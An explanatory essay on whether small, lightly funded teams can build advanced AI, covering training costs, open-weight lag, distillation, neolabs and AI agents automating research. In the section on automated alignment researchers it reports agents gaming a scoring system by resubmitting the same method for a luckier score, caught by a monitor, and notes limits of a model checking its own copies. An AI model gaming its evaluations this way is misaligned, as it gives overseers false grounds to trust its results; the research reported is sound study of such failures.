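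DeepSeek put the cost of R1 at $294,000, which excludes the cost of V3, the model R1 started from. TechSpot reports that R1 trained for 80 hours on 512 chips, which would come to only about $82,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Most of the rest of the $294,000 paid for a preliminary model whose results helped DeepSeek train R1.

DeepSeek has since reportedly closed a funding round of more than $7 billion, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026). The opinion piece treats the leading open-weight developers as heavily funded industrial laboratories.

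### Seven GPU-hours, and the three million before them

A team of ten, most of them at Stanford and the University of Washington, published *s1: Simple test-time scaling* in early 2025. The team, which included Fei-Fei Li, wanted to find the simplest way to build a reasoning model. They collected 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to generate a worked solution to each, including the reasoning. Then they trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate those solutions.

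The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours, which costs $14 at $2 an hour. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the original Qwen model solved 8 and the new one solved 15. The team raised that to 17 with a method they called budget forcing. When the model was about to end its reasoning, their program added the word "Wait", and the model often went back and found its mistake. The final score was higher than that of an early version of OpenAI's o1. Gemini, whose outputs were used to train the new model, solved 18.

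They also trained a model on all 59,000 examples, which took 394 GPU-hours and raised the score before budget forcing from 15 to only 16. This suggests that most of the ability was already in Qwen, and that a few good examples were enough to bring it out.

Alibaba had trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 32.5 billion parameters on that much data would take about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than V3 took. At DeepSeek's efficiency, that would be almost 3 million GPU-hours, around 400,000 times as many as the last step. A team can get a real improvement for $14, but only if it gets the first $6 million of computing for free and can use answers from a better model.

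### Seven million parameters

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau borrowed far less to build the Tiny Recursive Model. She works at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal and is the sole author of the October 2025 paper that describes the model, *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks*. It has about 7 million parameters, roughly one for every 96,000 in DeepSeek-V3. She trained it from scratch, without using a stronger model's answers. Training it for its hardest task takes about three days on four H100s, which would cost around $600 to rent.

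The task was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that Chollet devised to test whether a machine can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Jolicoeur-Martineau's model solved about 45 per cent of the puzzles in the first version of the test and 8 per cent in the harder second version. When the organisation behind the test ran the model on hidden puzzles, the scores were 40 and 6 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 37 and 5 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 about 16 and 1.

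The model repeatedly revises a draft answer. It keeps the draft alongside a set of working numbers and runs the same two-layer network over both. Six passes update the working numbers, and another pass uses them to update the answer. Each round of improvement repeats this cycle three times, and there can be up to 16 rounds. This repetition lets a very small network do as many steps of computation as a deep one. The idea of repeated revision came from a slightly earlier system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had 27 million parameters and scored 40 and 5 per cent in published tests. A team built that system, and Jolicoeur-Martineau, working alone, simplified it, made it smaller and got better results.

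It is also extremely narrow. It can't read a question or write a sentence. Before it attempts an ARC puzzle, it has to train on that puzzle's own example pairs and about a thousand altered copies, with the colours changed or the grid rotated. Sudoku needs a separately trained network. Large general models quickly overtook it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 50 per cent on the second version of ARC-AGI in December 2025. Carmack could fairly say that the tiny model proves his point about short programs, since its core code is a few hundred lines long. Nobody has shown whether anything similar would work on tasks that need knowledge of the world.

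### The price of last decade's frontier

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was among the best language models of its time. Karpathy has reproduced it repeatedly and published what each attempt cost. He rebuilt the model itself with llm.c, his 2024 program, while his nanochat project only matches GPT-2's test scores.

| Model | Chips | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 (Karpathy's estimate) | 32 Google TPUs | 168 hours | $43,000 |
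| llm.c, July 2024 | 8 H100s | 24 hours | $672 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 8 H100s | 3 hours | $73 |
| nanochat, March 2026 | 8 H100s | 2 hours | $48 |

The cost fell by a factor of about 900 in seven years, or 2.6 a year. If that rate also applied to the largest models, a run that costs $225 million today would in two and a half years cost about $20 million, the sum Carmack raised. The cost may well fall faster for large models, because small ones have gained the least from new methods.

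Much of the last saving in the table came from switching to a better collection of text that Nvidia had put online. Karpathy also used a training method that hobbyists had refined by competing to train a small GPT-2 in the shortest time. He knew from the start what score to aim for and that a model of about that size could reach it, which OpenAI had to find out in 2019. By the time one person could afford to repeat the work, the best models were several generations ahead.

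### Catching up and leading

Open-weight models show how quickly followers with more money than a hobbyist can catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached a given score on one long-running index to when an open-weight model with the same score was released.

By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95 days behind. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September. By 3 December, with no better open-weight model available, the delay had grown to 93 days. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when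 Amazon released it that week.

Other estimates are close to this. Epoch AI finds an average delay of four months since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimates the delay at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

The delay may be longer than public tests suggest. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 tests and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released, so the delay between laboratories could be a good deal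 longer than the delay between products, which his figures measure.

These followers aren't small teams either. Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world, and Blaze Media puts Moonshot's funding at about $2 billion. A small team can download the models they make, but running them is expensive. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla describes uses at least 64 chips. At $2 an hour each, 64 chips cost about $1.1 million a year. A funded startup could pay that, but most people who can download the model couldn't. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below the leader, while the best open model of any size was only a few points behind.

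Following is easier than leading because a follower knows that the result is possible and roughly what it takes. It can also buy newer chips and query the leader's model directly. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. If this continues, a small team might have an AGI on its own computers a few months after a large company built the first one. That would matter a great deal for safety, but it wouldn't mean that the small team could have built it.

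### How much distillation explains

The s1 team's use of Gemini was a small case of distillation, which Chinese companies do on an industrial scale. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and published its findings in November 2026. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports that distillation is attractive because a Chinese developer can ask an American model an expensive question once, keep the answer, and use it repeatedly to train its own models.

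Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then trained a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen on these examples. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

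A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with how Chinese developers work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials defended distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique. It isn't illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

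Both accounts come from interested parties, and neither gives a number. Copied answers don't easily explain DeepSeek-V3's efficient design or its 2.8 million GPU-hours, and Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. But 1,000 borrowed solutions roughly doubled Qwen's score on competition problems. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods, which falls between the two positions. That estimate covers published methods as well as distillation, so distillation alone would account for less.

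Which side is right hardly matters for a small team. Distillation can bring the team close to the leader cheaply, but it requires an existing model to learn from.

### Twenty-nine new laboratories

Investors are now funding a large test of whether small teams can lead. They are backing neolabs, which are young, privately funded AI companies that put long-term research before products. According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, *The Economist* counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion in total, an average of almost $800 million each. Fewer than 35 per cent (at most ten) had released anything commercial at the time of the count. Slightly more than half had published code, often as research demonstrations.

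**Safe Superintelligence.** Ilya Sutskever, of the AlexNet team, was chief scientist at OpenAI until 2024, when he left to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI). It had about 20 employees in early 2025. On its website, the company promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It had raised $3 billion by January 2026, and a further $5 billion from Nvidia brought the total to $8 billion, Singh reports. Sutskever thinks that today's models generalise much worse than people, and that finding out why is the central problem. He hasn't explained how he means to solve it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he said only that he had "some ideas that I think are promising". SSI had published no technical results by then.

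**Flapping Airplanes.** Ben Spector, his brother Asher and Aidan Smith founded this company to train models with far less data. In January 2026 it had 11 employees, including an 18-year-old high-school student, and had just raised $180 million, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article in Mint. By October it had raised another $1 billion at a reported valuation of $6 billion, though it had no product. It had about two dozen employees by then, according to Rojas (2026) in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*. If these figures are right, it has raised nearly $50 million per employee.

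The company has at least shown some engineering. A GPU normally runs a model as a long series of small programs, and parts of the chip sit idle while one finishes and the next begins. Flapping Airplanes is developing a "megakernel", one large program that does all the steps and can do arithmetic for some while others wait for memory. UA.News' *Flapping Airplanes raises $1B at $6B valuation* reports the founders' claim that it can train a model, answer users and run video games at the same time. This could make training cheaper by using existing chips better, but it doesn't provide the new way to learn that the company has promised. Asher Spector has talked of using data a million times more efficiently, but that is only a goal so far.

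**Ineffable Intelligence.** David Silver led much of Google DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. His London company aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. This approach is close to Byrnes's, though Byrnes starts from the brain. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. In September it added six people whom it calls cofounders, four of them from DeepMind. Three of those four had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II in 2019.

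The evidence for Ineffable's approach comes mainly from results its founders achieved at DeepMind, using DeepMind's computers. Games also provide a clear score, and the company will need a substitute for tasks that lack one.

**Keen Technologies**, Carmack's company, is the only one of the four that is small in both funding and staff. Its handful of researchers includes Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In a talk in May 2025, Carmack showed a robot that watches a real Atari console through a camera, moves the joystick and learns as it plays. He found that standard methods that do well in a simulated game perform badly when there is a short delay between seeing and acting. They also tend to forget one game while learning the next. Keen released the code for its robot. These are useful findings about problems that larger laboratories often skip, but DeepMind had a program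 playing dozens of simulated Atari games in 2015, and a toddler-like AI is still a long way off.

### What the money changes

The other three companies have small staffs but large budgets. Flapping Airplanes has raised $1.18 billion, enough to rent about 67,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour per GPU. AlexNet was trained on two gaming GPUs. Founders who believed Byrnes's estimate that one gaming GPU is enough for AGI wouldn't need nearly this much money, unless they expected to spend most of it on failed experiments and salaries.

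Sutskever has argued that research doesn't need the largest computers, pointing out that AlexNet used two GPUs and that no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64. He also argued that SSI's research budget is closer to its rivals' than it looks, because those companies spend so much on serving customers and on product staff. This is partly true, but Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 alone, more than SSI had raised in total by the end of that year.

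Ben Spector told the *Journal* that the winners are "small teams of brilliant young people" who can see a problem in a new way. He avoids hiring famous researchers and looks for newcomers who might otherwise have started a PhD or joined a trading firm. His investors at GV write in *Better Wings* that the big laboratories suffer from "scale orthodoxy", the belief that more computing and data will be enough. GV is the venture-capital arm of Google's parent company, so Google's owners, who will profit if that belief is right, may also profit from their investment in Spector if it is wrong.

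David Cahn of Sequoia, another investor, said that people in their mid-20s had historically done the best science, and mentioned Einstein, who was 26 in his most famous year. Jones's patent data are evidence against this, since inventors have been getting older as the amount to learn has grown. AI may be an exception if Sutskever's forty papers cover most of what matters.

Investors also have reasons to fund a laboratory even if it never builds AGI. Ámbito's *Neolabs* explains that a method that made training much cheaper would be valuable to every company already training models at scale. A fund can also afford many failures if one company succeeds. If each of 29 independent attempts had the 2 per cent chance that Carmack gave himself, the chance of at least one success would be 44 per cent. But the neolabs' chances are probably not independent, since many founders trained in the same few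 places and share the same doubts about LLMs.

Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital expects most of these startups to fail. He told the *Journal* that the vast majority will build something "just incrementally better", which won't matter. A startup that trains models for 20 per cent less than a giant does will still have far less computing power. To win, it needs a rare, large idea that it can keep to itself long enough to use.

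A small team also has to keep its people, because a founder who leaves a team of ten takes a lot of its knowledge with them. Large technology companies have offered AI experts more than $300 million. Thinking Machines Lab, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati started with $2 billion, lost one founder to Meta in October 2025 and two more to OpenAI the following January. SSI had already lost Daniel Gross, its first chief executive, to Meta. Dave Munichiello of GV said he now wonders whether founders "have four houses that they need to pay" or will stay for ten years.

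## Whether AI agents can stand in for a large research community

A small team that keeps losing researchers to richer companies could replace some of them with AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out many-step tasks with little supervision. A few people would choose the problems and judge the results, while thousands of agents would read papers, write code and run experiments. A team of twenty might then do as much research as a whole community.

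The startup Recursive Superintelligence is betting on something close to using AI agents in place of a large research community. In April 2026, four months after its founding, it had about 20 people and had raised at least $500 million, according to The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million*. Its founders include Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, and Tim Rocktäschel, formerly of Google DeepMind. They want to build an AI system that keeps improving itself without human involvement. As of that April, nobody had tested the idea over long periods.

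### Millions of person-years inside one company

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known description of agents doing most AI research. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional company with about 3,000 employees. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. That is 1.5 million person-years of coding every year, about 500 times what the company's staff could supply. By September, 300,000 copies of a better model run at about 50 times human thinking speed, or 15 million person-years a year. Byrnes presumably had totals like these in mind when he contrasted his own 30 person-years with millions.

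All this labour produces much less progress than its quantity would lead one to expect. In March the agents make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and experiments still need time and chips. In June the company uses 6 per cent of its compute to run agents and 25 per cent for their experiments. Progress is then ten times as fast as it would be without AI, but would drop by half if the human researchers left. With the September agents it is 50 times as fast, and a shortage of compute for experiments is still the main limit.

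Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the writers wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, but that many of its specifics were unlikely. They considered 2027 one of the most likely years, though their median dates were later. Second Thoughts reported that the same writers later estimated that AI was speeding up AI research only 17 per cent as much as they had predicted for that point.

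OpenBrain isn't a small team either, since it owns about a fifth of the world's AI compute. Real companies may already have enough chips for a workforce of that size. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours:

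10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the uncertainty range is 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes a model that is as good as an expert researcher and costs no more to run than today's models. It also assumes that OpenAI devotes all of its capacity to these researchers, leaving none for customers.

Companies are moving in this direction quickly. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic told outsiders AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

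### A hundred experiments a night

A small team with one GPU can already try using AI agents to do research. In March 2026, Karpathy (2026) released autoresearch, a small program that gives an agent a simplified version of his nanochat code. The agent repeatedly changes the code, trains a model for five minutes, checks whether the result has improved, and keeps or discards the change. A person writes the instructions in plain English and reads the log in the morning.

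The agent may edit only one file and has only one score to improve (techntrek, 2026). The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, and lower is better. Each experiment takes five minutes, so the agent can run about twelve an hour, or a hundred overnight.

*Auto-research*, by adlrocha, reports that the agent improved the score by 2.82 per cent in one 10.5-hour session on an H100 GPU. The agent had time for about 126 experiments, and renting the GPU at $2 an hour would have cost $21. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. The agent also found an omission that skilled people had missed in months of tuning the same code. One group of parameters lacked regularisation, a standard way to keep a model from fitting its training text too closely.

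This is useful work that a junior researcher might otherwise do, but the design limits what an agent can discover. Five minutes on an H100 allows at most 3 × 10^17 operations, far too few to discover an improvement such as DeepMind's rule for dividing compute between model size and text. The best settings also depend on the GPU. Autoresearch makes it easy to find many small improvements, but they may not carry over to a large model.

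### Agents against 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which compared agents with people. It used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Public tests already existed for each behaviour. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed training methods, and posted their results to a forum where the others could build on them. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

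For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

If a model improves from 0.4 to 0.7, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the tests for each problem with a geometric mean, which is zero if the score on any test fails to improve, so an agent couldn't win by doing well on a single test. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

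For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, though the agents also needed GPUs.

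The contest was uneven because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' winning score was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. But they show convincingly that agents can search for methods on a scale that people can't manage, provided somebody has already built good tests.

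Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own, so human direction added little on these problems. But the agents relied heavily on existing research. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods were versions of one approach that already dominated the literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier papers, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, and when they removed the forum, it fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. They ran each comparison only once, but the results suggest that agents benefit from a community's papers and from sharing their findings.

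### Proofs with almost no staff

Theoretical computer science suits a small team with agents particularly well, because it needs no large experiments and experts can check a proof. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Researchers had looked for such a method for decades, but the one they found in the 1990s relied on random choices.

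Khanna, Putterman and Song used GPT-6.2 Astra, a model anyone can pay to use, to solve a problem that a whole field had failed to solve. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that they credited the main ideas entirely to the model. Their own part was to verify, simplify and explain the result.

In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams overturned two assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The first concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that the work must grow essentially as n² for a list of *n* numbers, but the new method needs about n^1.9992 steps. The second concerned finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the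 exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

The practical gain is tiny. With a million numbers, n² is only about 1 per cent larger than n^1.9992, and the new method's overhead would probably cancel out the difference. The result matters because many other proofs depended on the old assumptions. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

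If AGI needs a few more mathematical ideas, a small team could now search for them much faster than Carmack could when he started, using models like these or those behind the local smoothing and Riemann proofs. But a proposed learning algorithm is harder to check than a proof, and it may look promising for years before anyone finds out whether it leads to AGI.

### Choosing what to try and noticing mistakes

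Agents do best when their work is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents finishing software projects that would take people months or years. In one, Claude wrote, almost entirely by itself, a C compiler, which is a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Research also requires someone to decide which projects are worth the effort before there are any results to check.

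Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE* (August 2026) by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Chance would give 50 per cent, so the model had only about a third of the human advantage over chance. With so few pairs, 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, in the same month that Khanna and his colleagues credited that model with their algorithm.

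Other evidence is more favourable to the models. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions during AI research with those of its own researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Choosing the next step in a project may be easier than choosing between projects, because earlier results narrow the options. If so, a small team could hand daily decisions to the models fairly soon but would still need people to choose the projects.

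Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

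How the models failed matters more for this question than their average scores. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts, had trouble picking out the main findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. A thousand agents with the same weaknesses wouldn't correct each other's mistakes the way a thousand independent researchers might. However, Epoch's tasks are a small sample from one organisation, and a model that scores 82 per cent on them could still save its staff a lot of time.

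Mistakes that nobody notices are a more serious danger. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much of the research on making AI safe has no clear test of success. Even without trying to deceive anyone, agents could produce convincing work with a systematic error that they and their supervisors miss. Everyone would then wrongly conclude that the next model was safe.

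A small team has fewer people to catch such errors. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote up 1,601 methods. At half an hour each, a person would need about 800 hours, or twenty working weeks, to read them all. An automated monitor flagged possible cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agents, reviewed each flagged case. It confirmed 39, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. This approach works for cheating with a recognisable pattern, but a model that checks copies of itself may miss the same errors they do.

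### When extra researchers stop helping

Even perfect agents could run short of compute for experiments. If a laboratory gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them may end up waiting for results. This is the compute bottleneck argument, and it explains why OpenBrain's millions of person-years speed up its progress so little.

The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express it with a standard production function. Research effort *F* depends on research compute *K* and labour *L*, which can come from people or agents:

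F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a lack of chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, a laboratory's compute limits its total research effort, however much labour it adds. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the form Tadepalli used for Anthropic.

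Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each, γ is 0.5, and only labour increases. Its research effort then grows as follows.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

With the low value, ten times the labour brings nearly all the possible benefit, and adding a million agents would at most double research effort. With the high value, a thousand times the labour multiplies research effort by 266.

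Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If a company responds by using much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58, which suggests that agents could do a great deal without more chips.

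They then measured compute as the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that each company could afford. A chip-hour may be worth less to a laboratory as its largest models grow, because an experiment on a tiny model reveals less about a giant one. The price of one of these large experiments rose faster than wages, because the models grew faster than computing got cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on them, as if they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

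The two estimates disagree because nobody knows how large an experiment has to be. Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle this because they had only 27 yearly observations and no figures for how research compute changed over time. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, which fixed the number of large experiments a company could run. If agents became better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, the bottleneck would also loosen, and data from before 2025 can't reflect that.

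*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes these estimates as inconclusive and does not rely on σ. It instead considers how much research productivity rises when a model gains one point on Epoch AI's index of ability. By its rough calculation, progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips if each point raised productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points. That is about 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain (1.15^16 ≈ 9.4), and even the reported fourfold gain is probably too high. But the gain per point appears to be rising.

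Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of AI fully automating AI research. Their calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data, and they call the evidence on compute mixed. Both results could be right, because theirs describes a future in which agents do all the research, while the 9 per cent describes engineers who still work alongside agents.

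Agents working in parallel can also duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for this by raising research effort to a power λ, which is below 1 when there is duplication. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times the effort would produce only ten times the progress. This happened on a small scale when nearly all of Chen and colleagues' agents chose the same approach to flattery.

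### Whether agents favour small teams or large ones

One argument for small teams is that agents' labour is cheap. At $4 an hour, the $500 million that Recursive Superintelligence raised would pay for 125 million hours of agents' work, or 62,500 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. Carmack's $20 million would pay for 2,500 person-years, close to Turing's 3,000. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a good researcher's, and spending all the money on agents would leave neither company anything for experiments. But labour used to be what a team of ten most obviously lacked, and now the team can rent a great deal of it without persuading anyone to join. If agents largely duplicate each other's work, a giant company also gains little from having a hundred times as many.

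Large companies can answer that they own the AI agents everyone else rents. By Chan and colleagues' estimate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, more than 300 times as many as Recursive Superintelligence could hire for a year with all the money it had raised. Large companies also have the chips for experiments. The company with the most compute can run the most experiments, which are scarce if σ is low, and the most agents, which can replace experiments if σ is high.

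A large company can also keep its best agents for itself. Khanna and his colleagues used a model that anyone could pay to use, but the model that produced the 3SUM proof was not available to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI could also refuse to serve a small team that threatened to overtake them. The team could instead download an open-weight model, but those are some months behind the best models, and running thousands of copies takes a lot of chips. Either way, the agents come from the large companies or from the shared research base, so a team that relies on them is still drawing on the work of thousands of other people.

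Small teams would have their best chance if Byrnes is right that AGI needs only about ten data-centre chips. Small teams and large companies could then both run every experiment they wanted, and success would depend on trying the right idea. *TASTE* suggests that people are still better than models at choosing between proposals, so twenty researchers with unusual judgement could use agents to pursue an approach that the large companies ignore. That advantage would last only until models learned to choose as well as people do. A large company could then have its agents try the neglected approaches too, all at once.
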